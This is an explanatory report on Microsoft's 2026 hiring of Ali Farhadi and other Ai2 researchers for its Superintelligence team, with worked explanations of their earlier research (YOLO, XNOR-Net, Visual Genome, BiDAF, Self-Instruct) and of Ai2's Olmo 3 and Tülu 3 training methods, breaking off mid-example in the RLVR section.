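# Microsoft's 2026 hiring of Ali Farhadi and other Ai2 researchers for its Superintelligence team

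## The people, the two organisations and the terms needed to follow the story

In March 2026 Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher who had just resigned as chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Three colleagues moved at the same time: Hanna Hajishirzi, who works on language models; Ranjay Krishna, who works on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer until that month. All four joined the Superintelligence team, the group in the Microsoft AI division that trains the company's own models. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, broke the story, and Farhadi confirmed it on LinkedIn on 24 March, twelve days after Ai2 announced his resignation. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the group that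 developed Olmo, the institute's main language model.

### Ai2, the Allen School and Microsoft AI

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. About 200 people worked there when Farhadi resigned, according to GeekWire. Besides Olmo, the institute develops the Molmo family of multimodal models and applies AI to climate, conservation and health. It releases nearly all of this work for free. In a parting statement, Farhadi put the total at more than 300 models and other releases, downloaded more than 33 million times.

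Most of Ai2's money now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. Ai2 also gets money from Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a five-year, $152 million project supported by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip company Nvidia.

People often confuse Ai2 with the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering (the Allen School), the computer science department of the University of Washington (UW), also in Seattle. The school is much older than Ai2. *Paul G. Allen School History and Growth* (Lazowska, 2026) traces it to a graduate programme that the university set up in 1967. It had seven faculty members in 1970 and the equivalent of 93 full-time ones in 2025–26. It took Allen's name only in 2017, when the university's regents turned the department into a school and Allen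 gave it an endowment. In the university's announcement, Hank Levy, the school's director at the time, said Allen had "independently created" his research institutes (University of Washington, 2017). The Allen School's website lists Ai2 among its neighbours, alongside Google and Microsoft Research.

Ai2 and the University of Washington share people. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna each held a post at both, and in early 2026 Ai2's *About us* listed the university's 33rd president and an emeritus professor of the Allen School among its board members. News reports said Microsoft was hiring researchers "from" Ai2 and the university, but the three professors left only Ai2 and kept their faculty positions. Holding a university post and a company job at the same time is called a dual appointment. The practice is common in computer science and has its own rules and critics.

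Mustafa Suleyman, who previously ran the start-up Inflection AI, has led Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI (MAI), as chief executive. The names of its in-house models begin with MAI. On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced a new team within the division in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) and took charge of it. Karén Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, and other senior researchers moved to the same work. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) explained that, until shortly before the announcement, a contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by itself.

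"Superintelligence" has no agreed definition. Suleyman defined AGI as the point where a machine matches human performance at all tasks, and placed superintelligence far beyond that. Fortune (2025) set a lower bar for AGI, matching an individual human at most cognitive tasks, and Axios treated the two terms as nearly synonymous. Suleyman narrows the aim by calling it "humanist" superintelligence. The post describes systems for particular fields, with limits on how far they may act on their own, and gives three examples: a personal AI companion, medical diagnosis, and research towards cheap clean energy. In practice, the name describes a long-term ambition, and the team's daily work is training models for Microsoft's products.

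Until 17 March 2026, Suleyman also ran the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. That day, the company merged the consumer and commercial versions under another executive, Jacob Andreou, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026). In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Suleyman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that Suleyman would now concentrate on building models, with a five-year horizon. The Ai2 hires became public a week later.

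### The four hires

Farhadi had been a professor at the Allen School since 2012 and first joined Ai2 in 2015 to lead its computer vision research, according to Ai2's biography of him. While there, he co-founded Xnor.ai, a company that made AI models small enough to run on phones and other devices. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and Farhadi led machine learning work at Apple before returning to Ai2 as chief executive in July 2023. In early March 2026 he still held that post, along with a seat on Ai2's board and his UW professorship. By late August, Foley (2026) described him in *Microsoft 2.5* as the leader of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, the role that Suleyman had announced for himself nine months earlier.

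Hajishirzi was the Torode Family Professor at the Allen School and a senior research director at Ai2, where she led the Olmo project jointly with Noah Smith, another professor with posts at both places. On her home page, she describes Olmo as an attempt to establish a science of language modelling. She was also a co-principal investigator of OMAI, Ai2's largest outside grant. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* credited her with leading OMAI, but the Allen School names Smith as its principal investigator, and he stayed at Ai2.

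Krishna was an assistant professor at the Allen School and a research scientist at Ai2, and led the development of Molmo. In the week before the news broke, Krishna and Hajishirzi were still representing Ai2 at Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose. Hajishirzi sat on a panel there about open models with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Lebrecht is the only one of the four without a UW faculty post. She has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from Brown University and co-founded Neon Labs before working with Farhadi at Xnor.ai, Apple and Ai2, where she was chief operating officer. Ai2 announced her departure together with Farhadi's. *Molmo and PixMo* (2025), the paper that introduced the Molmo models, includes all four among its many authors.

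### How models are trained, released and measured

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, and usually the largest. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of France is", the standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.39. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.69. A large model makes trillions of these predictions during pretraining, and in the process it learns grammar, facts and much else.

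The first stage of training produces a model that continues text but is not yet an assistant. If asked "What is the capital of France?", it may reply "What is the capital of Spain?", because many web pages list one quiz question after another. In the later stages, called post-training, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers and reward it for better responses, until it follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools such as a search engine. Microsoft told GeekWire in May that the former Ai2 researchers were working on the Superintelligence team's core mission and on post-training.

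A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but had stopped being one well before 2026, because newer models were more capable. Microsoft AI (2026) advertises MAI-Transcribe-2, which turns speech into text, as a leader in accuracy, but it is not a frontier model because it does only one job. When Suleyman launched the Superintelligence team in November 2025, he told Axios it would be "a good year or two" before it produced frontier models, which put the earliest date at late 2026.

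Frontier developers mostly keep their models on their own computers and sell access. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and evaluation tools. News reports tend to call both "open-source", but the practical difference is large. If a model scores very well on a mathematics test, a researcher with only the weights can rerun the test and get the same score, but needs the training data to check whether the model was trained on the questions and answers.

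Full openness also lets outsiders learn how to build a model from scratch. *Molmo and PixMo* says that researchers learned little about this from the strongest open-weight models that combined vision and language at the time. Those models relied heavily on training data generated by closed commercial models, so in effect they copied the closed models' abilities. Ai2's releases are fully open. A recent small one is DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* links to the technical report, model, code and data.

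Parameter counts such as that one are the usual measure of a model's size, but many large models have two counts, total and active. In a mixture of experts, part of the network consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. If a model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses and eight experts of 10 billion each, and the router picks two experts per token, the model has 90 billion parameters in total, but only 30 billion are active for any one token.

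The number of active parameters determines how much computation a model does, and the total number determines how much memory it needs. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the imaginary model needs about 60 billion operations per token, where a conventional model of the same total size would need 180 billion. The computer must still hold all 90 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may use any expert, and at two bytes each they fill 180 gigabytes. A comparison of two models' sizes is therefore of little use unless it is clear which count it uses.

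### Dates

- 2014: Paul Allen founds Ai2 in Seattle.
- July 2023: Farhadi returns to Ai2 as chief executive.
- August 2025: FFST, now Ai2's main funder, launches publicly.
- 6 November 2025: Suleyman announces Microsoft's Superintelligence team.
- 12 March 2026: Ai2 announces that Farhadi and Lebrecht are leaving; Peter Clark becomes interim chief executive.
- 17 March 2026: Microsoft takes Copilot off Suleyman's hands so that he can concentrate on models.
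- 24 March 2026: Farhadi confirms the move to Microsoft, with Hajishirzi, Krishna and Lebrecht.
- May 2026: GeekWire reports that at least ten former Ai2 staff now work at Microsoft.
- Early September 2026: Microsoft moves AI Frontiers, a Microsoft Research group of about 50, into Microsoft AI, as Langford (2026), in *The End of AI Frontiers*, recounts.
- 1 December 2026: Ai2 releases DR Tulu 2.

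## 2012 to 2023: The early research of Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna

Before they built large models at Ai2, Farhadi and Krishna worked on computer vision, and Hajishirzi worked on programs that read text and answer questions. Their best-known results from those years are in five papers, each with between four and twelve authors. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. Farhadi is the last author of YOLO and XNOR-Net, Hajishirzi is the last author of BiDAF and Self-Instruct, and Krishna is the first author of Visual Genome.

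### YOLO

Object detection means finding every object in an image, drawing a box around it and naming it. In 2015 most detectors did this by running an image classifier many times on different parts of the picture. R-CNN, one of the leading methods, classified about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, then adjusted the boxes and removed duplicates. This took more than 40 seconds per image. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, replaced these steps with a single neural network, YOLO, which processes the full image once and outputs all the boxes and labels together.

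YOLO divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, with five numbers for each: two for the position of its centre, one each for its width and height, and a confidence score. The cell also gives a probability for each of the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark at the time. That makes 30 numbers per cell (2 × 5 + 20) and 1,470 for the image, which describe 98 possible boxes.

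The confidence score should be zero if the cell contains no object. Otherwise it should equal the "intersection over union" of the predicted box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes measure 10 by 10 and one lies 5 units to the right of the other. They share an area of 50 and cover 150, so the result is one third. Redmon and colleagues required more than one half for a correct detection, so this box would count as badly placed. YOLO multiplies the confidence by the class probability to get a final score. A box with a confidence of 0.6, in a cell with a probability of 0.8 for "dog", scores 0.48 as a dog. YOLO then discards boxes that score below a threshold.

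The table compares YOLO with other detectors of 2015 on PASCAL VOC 2007. Mean average precision is a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. DPM is an older method that slides a classifier across the image, and Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are quicker successors to R-CNN.

| Detector | Mean average precision | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| DPM (30 Hz version) | 26.1 | 30 |
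| Fast YOLO (smaller network) | 52.7 | 155 |
| YOLO | 63.4 | 45 |
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0 | 0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (most accurate version) | 73.2 | 7 |

YOLO was 90 times as fast as Fast R-CNN but 6.6 points less accurate. It scored more than twice as high as DPM, the only earlier method that ran in real time, although DPM was trained on less data.

Most of YOLO's errors were boxes in slightly the wrong place. It also struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds, because each cell could predict only one kind of object. But it mistook background for an object far less often than Fast R-CNN did, because it used the whole image as context. It also handled unfamiliar kinds of pictures better. When Redmon and colleagues tested detectors on people in Picasso's paintings, YOLO scored 53.3, compared with 59.2 on photographs, while R-CNN scored 10.4 on the paintings and 54.2 on photographs.

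Joseph Redmon, then at the University of Washington, seems to deserve most of the credit for the design. According to the paper, the grid came from his earlier system for finding places where a robot could grip an object, and the training software was also his. Ross Girshick of Facebook, another of the four authors, had developed R-CNN and Fast R-CNN, the methods that YOLO was competing with. Farhadi is listed last, which suggests that he was a supervisor, but the paper doesn't specify who did what.

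*A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes YOLO as one of the most widely used detectors for real-time work, including autonomous driving, robotics and video surveillance.

### XNOR-Net

YOLO reached its speed on a powerful graphics card, but Farhadi's next well-known project, *XNOR-Net* (Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues, 2016), was meant for phones and other devices without one. AlexNet, the first network of its type to do well at recognising images in the large ImageNet collection, has 61 million parameters, fills 249 megabytes and needs 1.5 billion high-precision operations to classify one picture. *XNOR-Net* reduced the memory and computation needed by storing each weight in one bit instead of the usual 32.

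Networks such as AlexNet rely on filters, which are small sets of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the input value under it and adds up the products. Rastegari and colleagues replaced each filter W with an approximation:

W ≈ αB

B contains only the values +1 and −1, and α is a single positive number for the whole filter. The best B and α are the ones that minimise the squared error J. For a filter with n weights,

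J = ‖W − αB‖² = nα² − 2α(W·B) + W·W

Every entry of B has a square of 1, so the first term is the same for every B. W·W does not depend on B or α, so for any given α the error is smallest when W·B is largest. That happens when each entry of B has the same sign as the weight it replaces, so B = sign(W), and W·B is then the sum of the absolute weights. Setting the derivative of J with respect to α to zero gives α = (W·B)/n, which is the mean absolute weight.

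Take the filter W = (0.6, −0.2, 0.3, −0.5):

- The signs give B = (+1, −1, +1, −1).
- The mean absolute weight is α = (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.4.
- The approximation is αB = (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4), with a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10.

With the signs alone, the squared error would be 1.54. For the input (2, 1, 3, 1), the filter's original weights give 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4. The approximation gives 0.4 × (2 − 1 + 3 − 1) = 1.2, with one multiplication instead of four.

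The four original weights take up 128 bits. The binary version takes up 36, four for the weights and 32 for α. The saving is greater in real filters, which are larger. A filter with 2,304 weights, a common size in networks of the time, shrinks from 73,728 bits to 2,336, making it almost 32 times smaller.

Each training step changes the weights only slightly, and rounding them to +1 or −1 would erase most of these changes. Rastegari and colleagues therefore kept the full-precision weights during training. They used the binary weights to compute the output and the gradients, then applied the updates to the full-precision ones, which are no longer needed once training ends.

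Binary weights alone save memory but only about double the speed, and on some processors they bring no speed-up. The full XNOR-Net also turns the inputs into +1 and −1 for a larger gain. Multiplying two such values is the same as checking whether they match, which computers do with a logical operation called XNOR. An ordinary processor can do 64 of these in one clock cycle. In theory, this made a typical filter operation 62 times as fast. The measured speed was 58 times as fast, but that was for a single operation and excluded memory access time, so a whole application would gain less.

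The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the version and the network. The figures are the percentage of ImageNet pictures for which the network's top guess, out of 1,000 categories, was right.

| Network | Full precision | Binary weights | Binary weights and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 51.2 |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3 | 65.5 | not reported |

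The abstract's claim that binary weights match full precision is true of AlexNet, but the newer ResNet-18 lost 8.5 points of accuracy. The 58-fold speed-up requires binary inputs as well, which lowered accuracy by 12.4 points on AlexNet and 18.1 on ResNet-18. Even so, this was much more accurate than BinaryNet, an earlier method with binary weights and inputs, which reached 27.9% with AlexNet. The scaling factor, α, explains part of the improvement. When Rastegari and colleagues let the binary-weight network learn α in training instead of computing it from the formula, accuracy dropped from 56.8% to 46.2%.

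Mohammad Rastegari, the first author, and Vicente Ordonez both worked at Ai2. Redmon was the third author, and Farhadi, again last, listed both Ai2 and the university as affiliations. Developers still shrink models by storing weights in fewer bits, though four or eight bits are much more common than one.

### Xnor.ai, Apple and the return to Ai2

Farhadi commercialized this research through Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spinout that he ran as chief executive. Apple bought the company in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and GeekWire called the sale one of Ai2's biggest commercial successes. Little is public about Farhadi's three years at Apple, and his Ai2 biography mentions only "next-generation machine learning efforts".

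Oren Etzioni, Ai2's first chief executive, announced in 2022 that he would step down, and the search for his successor took nearly a year. According to GeekWire, three board members took part and cut a list of more than 50 candidates to six finalists. One of the three was Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, which hired Farhadi less than three years after Lee helped choose him for Ai2. Lee praised Farhadi's ability to "channel deep scientific research into product solutions".

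### Visual Genome

A detector such as YOLO can find a man and a horse in a photograph, but its output does not show whether the man is riding the horse or standing next to it. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset for training models on such relationships. Krishna was then at Stanford University, as was Fei-Fei Li, the last of the paper's twelve authors. Farhadi had worked on the same problem. In 2011, he and Amin Sadeghi introduced a dataset that covered 17 relationships, such as a person riding a horse, compared with more than 13,000 in Visual Genome.

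More than 33,000 people annotated the photographs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers could earn $6 to $8 an hour if they worked continuously. Collecting the data took six months, after 15 months of trying out different formats.

In early trials, workers who had to list relationships directly kept to easy ones, such as a man wearing a shirt. People who described a picture in ordinary language began with its most important part and then moved on to the rest. Krishna and colleagues therefore collected descriptions first and extracted the structure afterwards:

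1. A worker draws boxes around three regions of the photograph and describes each in a short phrase. Other workers add more until there are 50. Software rejects any phrase too similar to an earlier one for the same picture, or to the 100 most common phrases in the dataset, such as "sky is blue".
2. Another worker picks out the objects in each phrase and draws a tight box around each one. For "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", these are the woman, the shorts and the man.
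3. Workers add attributes and relationships. In the example, the woman has the attribute *standing*, and the relationships are *in(woman, shorts)* and *behind(woman, man)*.
4. Software finds boxes that overlap heavily, and workers confirm whether they show the same object. Merging these joins the separate descriptions into one network for the whole picture, a "scene graph".

The team kept an annotation if at least two of three workers judged it correct. For objects, the team used a faster checking method that Krishna had also helped develop. Workers separately wrote questions and answers about the pictures.

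Stanford University's page for the Visual Genome dataset lists 108,077 images, with 5.4 million region descriptions, 3.8 million objects, 2.8 million attributes, 2.3 million relationships and 1.7 million questions with answers. That is an average of 35 objects per image. The 2016 paper has lower figures, with about 21 objects per image. The dataset's download page lists later versions, up to July 2017.

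Researchers could use this data to train and test models that predict how two objects relate, or that describe one part of a picture instead of the whole. Early results were poor on tasks that needed reasoning. For questions beginning with "why", a baseline model's top 100 guesses included the right answer only 3.4% of the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged a bias in the pictures, which came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and over-represent people and sports.

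Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC) downloaded a copy of the dataset in January 2026, according to its *visualgenome* page. Krishna later led Molmo at Ai2, which also relied on people describing images in detail.

### BiDAF

Farhadi and Hajishirzi were writing papers together by 2016. One of them, *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), introduced BiDAF, a model that takes a paragraph and a question and marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. Minjoon Seo, the first author, did most of the work as an intern at Ai2. Hajishirzi was the last author and listed only the university as her affiliation.

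BiDAF relies on attention, a way of weighting parts of the input by their relevance. Many earlier models used the question to weight the words of the paragraph, then lost detail by compressing the result into a single vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). BiDAF keeps a separate vector for every word of the paragraph, and it computes attention both from the question to the paragraph and from the paragraph to the question.

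The model has six layers. The first three turn each word of the paragraph and the question into a vector, based on its spelling, its usual meaning and the words around it. The fourth layer computes a similarity score for every pairing of a paragraph word with a question word. The result is a table with one row for each paragraph word. The model uses the table in two ways:

- Within each row, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 1 and 0, for example, become about 0.73 and 0.27. These weights show which question words matter to that paragraph word.
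- The model also takes the highest score from each row and applies softmax to those. The resulting weights show which paragraph words matter most to the question.

The fifth layer combines this information across the paragraph. The last layer gives each word a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it, and the model selects the start and end whose probabilities have the highest product.

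Seo and colleagues tested BiDAF on SQuAD, a Stanford collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. A single model gave exactly the right words for 68.0% of the test questions, just behind the 68.4% of R-Net, from Microsoft Research Asia. Twelve BiDAF models together reached 73.3%, the best result on the leaderboard on 6 December 2016. On a separate set of questions, a single model scored 67.7%, but only 57.2% without the attention weights on the question words and 63.6% without those on the paragraph words.

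The model was tiny by today's standards, with 2.6 million parameters, and trained in about 20 hours on one graphics card. According to *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey of the field, other researchers widely adopted attention in both directions. Large pretrained models later displaced networks designed for a single task, and Hajishirzi's best-known work of the following years was on making the pretrained models useful.

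### Self-Instruct

Teaching a pretrained model to follow instructions takes many examples, which are slow and expensive for people to write. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues had the model write most of the examples itself. The first author was Yizhong Wang of the University of Washington. Hajishirzi, the last of seven authors, by then listed both the university and Ai2 as affiliations, as did Noah Smith, who later co-led Olmo with her.

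The authors and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one example of how to carry it out. They then used GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, to produce more:

1. A program picks eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model once it has produced some, and presents them as a numbered list. GPT-3 continues the list with new tasks.
2. GPT-3 labels each new task as classification or not. Classification means choosing from a fixed set of answers, such as "positive" or "negative".
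3. GPT-3 writes examples. For most tasks it writes the input and then the answer. For classification it starts with the answer, because otherwise the examples lean towards one label. Asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct ones.
4. Filters remove faulty examples and any instruction that is too similar to one already in the pool. The rest join the pool, and the process starts again.

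This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples and cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. One author checked 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Every part was valid in only 54% of the examples.

Training GPT-3 on this flawed data still raised its score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 language tasks that it had not trained on. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human-written examples and private user data, scored 40.8. The low starting point makes the gain look larger than it was, since the original GPT-3 often produced irrelevant text and failed to stop when it should. But the newly trained model also did well on 252 new, more practical instructions, such as writing emails and code. It was about 5% behind the same version of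 InstructGPT on these, and further behind OpenAI's newer versions. Two of the paper's authors rated the responses without knowing which model had written each one.

More data of the same kind brought little further benefit beyond about 16,000 instructions. But results improved by 10% when Wang and colleagues had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers. A developer could therefore train a cheap model to follow instructions by copying a stronger model's answers, and others soon did so. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) cites Alpaca, a Stanford model that combined Self-Instruct with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as a notable application. The paper also extends Self-Instruct by steering the model towards particular topics so that the instructions vary more.

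Wang and colleagues published their code and data, but GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers. They paid the company $338 to train it on their examples but could not find out which of its parameters the training had changed. They wrote that companies did not release the data behind such models, so it was now up to academia to work out why the models succeeded and to build more open ones.

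## 2023 to March 2026: The open models built at Ai2

In May 2023 Ai2 announced that it would build an open language model, Olmo, and released the first versions in February 2024. Two more generations followed, along with Tülu, a post-training method, and Olmo Hybrid, a variant with a different internal design. Krishna's group built Molmo, which works with images as well as text. Ai2 published its methods in detail, so outsiders can see how the people Microsoft hired train models.

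Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the third generation, which Ai2 released in November 2025 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both models are dense, which means that every token uses all of the parameters. The larger one went through four stages:

| Stage | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Language and general knowledge |
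| Mid-training | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | Maths, code and answering questions |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | Handling texts of up to 65,536 tokens |
| Post-training | About 2.5 million examples and prompts | Reasoning and following instructions |

### Collecting the text

The first Olmo models were trained on Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens. To check the collection, its makers trained a small model (1.2 billion parameters) on it. *Dolma* (2024) reports that this model scored slightly higher on average than TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on about as many tokens, but beat it on only four of the eight tests.

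Olmo 3 used a new collection, Dolma 3. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the team threw away more than 96% of the pages it started with:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages collected up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Remove spam, adult content, text in other languages and pages that are too short, too long or repetitive | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
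| Remove near copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers | 9.8 billion |
| Remove long passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |

Ai2 also collected 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites, and converted them to plain text with its own software, olmOCR. About 100 million remained after Ai2 filtered them for language, quality and personal information. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens in the final mix, PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. Most of the rest was mathematical text.

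The proportions affect what a model is good at, but nobody can afford to train a large model on every possible mix. The team used many tiny models instead:

1. Divide the data into groups, such as 24 topics for web pages.
2. Train about five tiny models per group, each on a different random mix. Each has 30 million parameters and sees 3 billion tokens.
3. Test all of them, and fit a formula that predicts the score on each task from the mix.
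4. Find the mix with the best predicted average, without repeating any group more than about four to seven times.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training the 120 tiny models for 24 topics therefore takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 0.01% of what the 32-billion-parameter model needed. The formula favoured science, mathematics and software over other topics. Billion-parameter models trained on the new mix did worse than those trained on the natural one on only 13 of 54 tasks.

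Within each topic, the team repeated the best pages and dropped the worst. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

### Pretraining and mid-training

The team pretrained the larger model on 512 Nvidia H100 chips for nine and a half days, then on 1,024 for another 35. Each chip could process 1,960 tokens a second. At that speed, the cluster would have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens, but crashes and slower periods reduced that total by about a fifth.

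Mid-training uses the same next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Olmo's second generation already included this stage. Ai2 released those models, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, between November 2024 and March 2025. Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 12.7 to 41.7.

Olmo 3's mid-training set was about 27% web pages, 20% code, 19% maths, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions and 5% PDFs. More than half of it was synthetic, meaning that a model or another program produced it. For example, for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the team had a model write 100 similar ones. Models then solved them in Python and wrote conversations about the solutions.

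To test a new dataset with little compute, the team trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with the same model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. One dataset consisted of Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions. It raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 22.4 to 21.2. The team then used promising datasets in five rounds of full trial runs, with 100 billion tokens per run.

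When the team included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model began to produce them in its answers. The scoring software could not read these answers, so the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. The team replaced the markers with blank lines.

The researchers ran the final mid-training of the 32-billion-parameter model twice, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. The maths score was 48.4 before mid-training. The two models scored 66.8 and 65.4, and the averaged model scored 69.7. The code score rose from 29.8 to 39.7. These are large gains for about 4% more tokens, though the new data closely resembled some of the tests.

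The team also searched the mid-training data for benchmark questions and removed them. Some popular public datasets contained entire test sets. Removing the questions lowered some scores, as expected if the model had memorised answers, but the GSM8K score went up. The developers of Marin, a fully open model from Stanford, had seen something similar, and Ettinger and colleagues repeat their explanation that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

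### Long documents

A language model uses attention, as BiDAF did, to decide which earlier words matter for the next one. It stores two vectors for every earlier token in every layer, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. In the smaller Olmo 3, the two vectors together contain 8,192 numbers and take up 16 kilobytes. For 65,536 tokens, that comes to 1.07 gigabytes per layer, or 34 gigabytes for all 32 layers.

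Olmo 3 reduces this with sliding-window attention. In three of every four layers, a token can use only the last 4,096 tokens. Those 24 layers then need about 0.07 gigabytes each, and the total falls to about 10 gigabytes. The other eight layers still cover the whole text, so information from the beginning can reach the end.

During pretraining, the models processed at most 8,192 tokens at a time. The long-context stage extended this to 65,536 by training mainly on scientific PDFs. Few long documents come with exercises, so the team used an older Olmo model to write some and inserted them into the text. One kind involved counting how often a certain word occurred in the section. About a third of the training data consisted of long documents, because a higher share harmed performance on short texts.

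On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the larger model scored 96.1 at 4,096 tokens and 79.7 at 65,536. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scored 80.7 at the longer length, and Mistral Small 3.1 scored 88.8. The stage also lowered the average maths score from 69.7 to 61.4.

### Tülu 3

Olmo 3's post-training grew out of Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in November 2024. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 rather than pretraining a model, and published all the data and code for turning Llama into an assistant. Training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

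**Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on 939,344 prompts with good answers, learning to predict the answers token by token. Some prompts came from real users and existing public datasets. GPT-4o wrote many others. To keep them varied, the team asked it to write from the viewpoints of about 250,000 imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. This method descends from Self-Instruct but uses a stronger model to write the prompts.

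The different kinds of data had largely separate effects. Without the maths data, the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the safety data, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. This stage took little computing power. Training took six hours on 32 chips for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50 hours on 64 chips for the 70-billion-parameter model.

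**Preference optimisation.** Here the model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), maximises

log σ( β log [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

In this formula, y₁ is the better answer and y₂ the worse one. π is the probability the current model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the pairs.

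At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training makes the better answer twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the expression inside the brackets becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and σ rises to 0.8. Lambert and colleagues divided each logarithm by the length of the answer so that long answers would not dominate.

**RLVR.** Both earlier stages depend on somebody, or some model, supplying good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name and used the method for maths and for instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs". The aim is to maximise

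E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[R] is the average reward. An answer earns a fixed reward if it passes the check and nothing if it fails. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge.

Take this problem: "A school buys 3 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 17. How many are left?" The right answer is 3 × 24 − 17 = 55. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and that the starting model gets it right a quarter of the time. For simplicity, treat all right answers as one answer and all wrong ones as another. With β = 0.5, the objective has these values:

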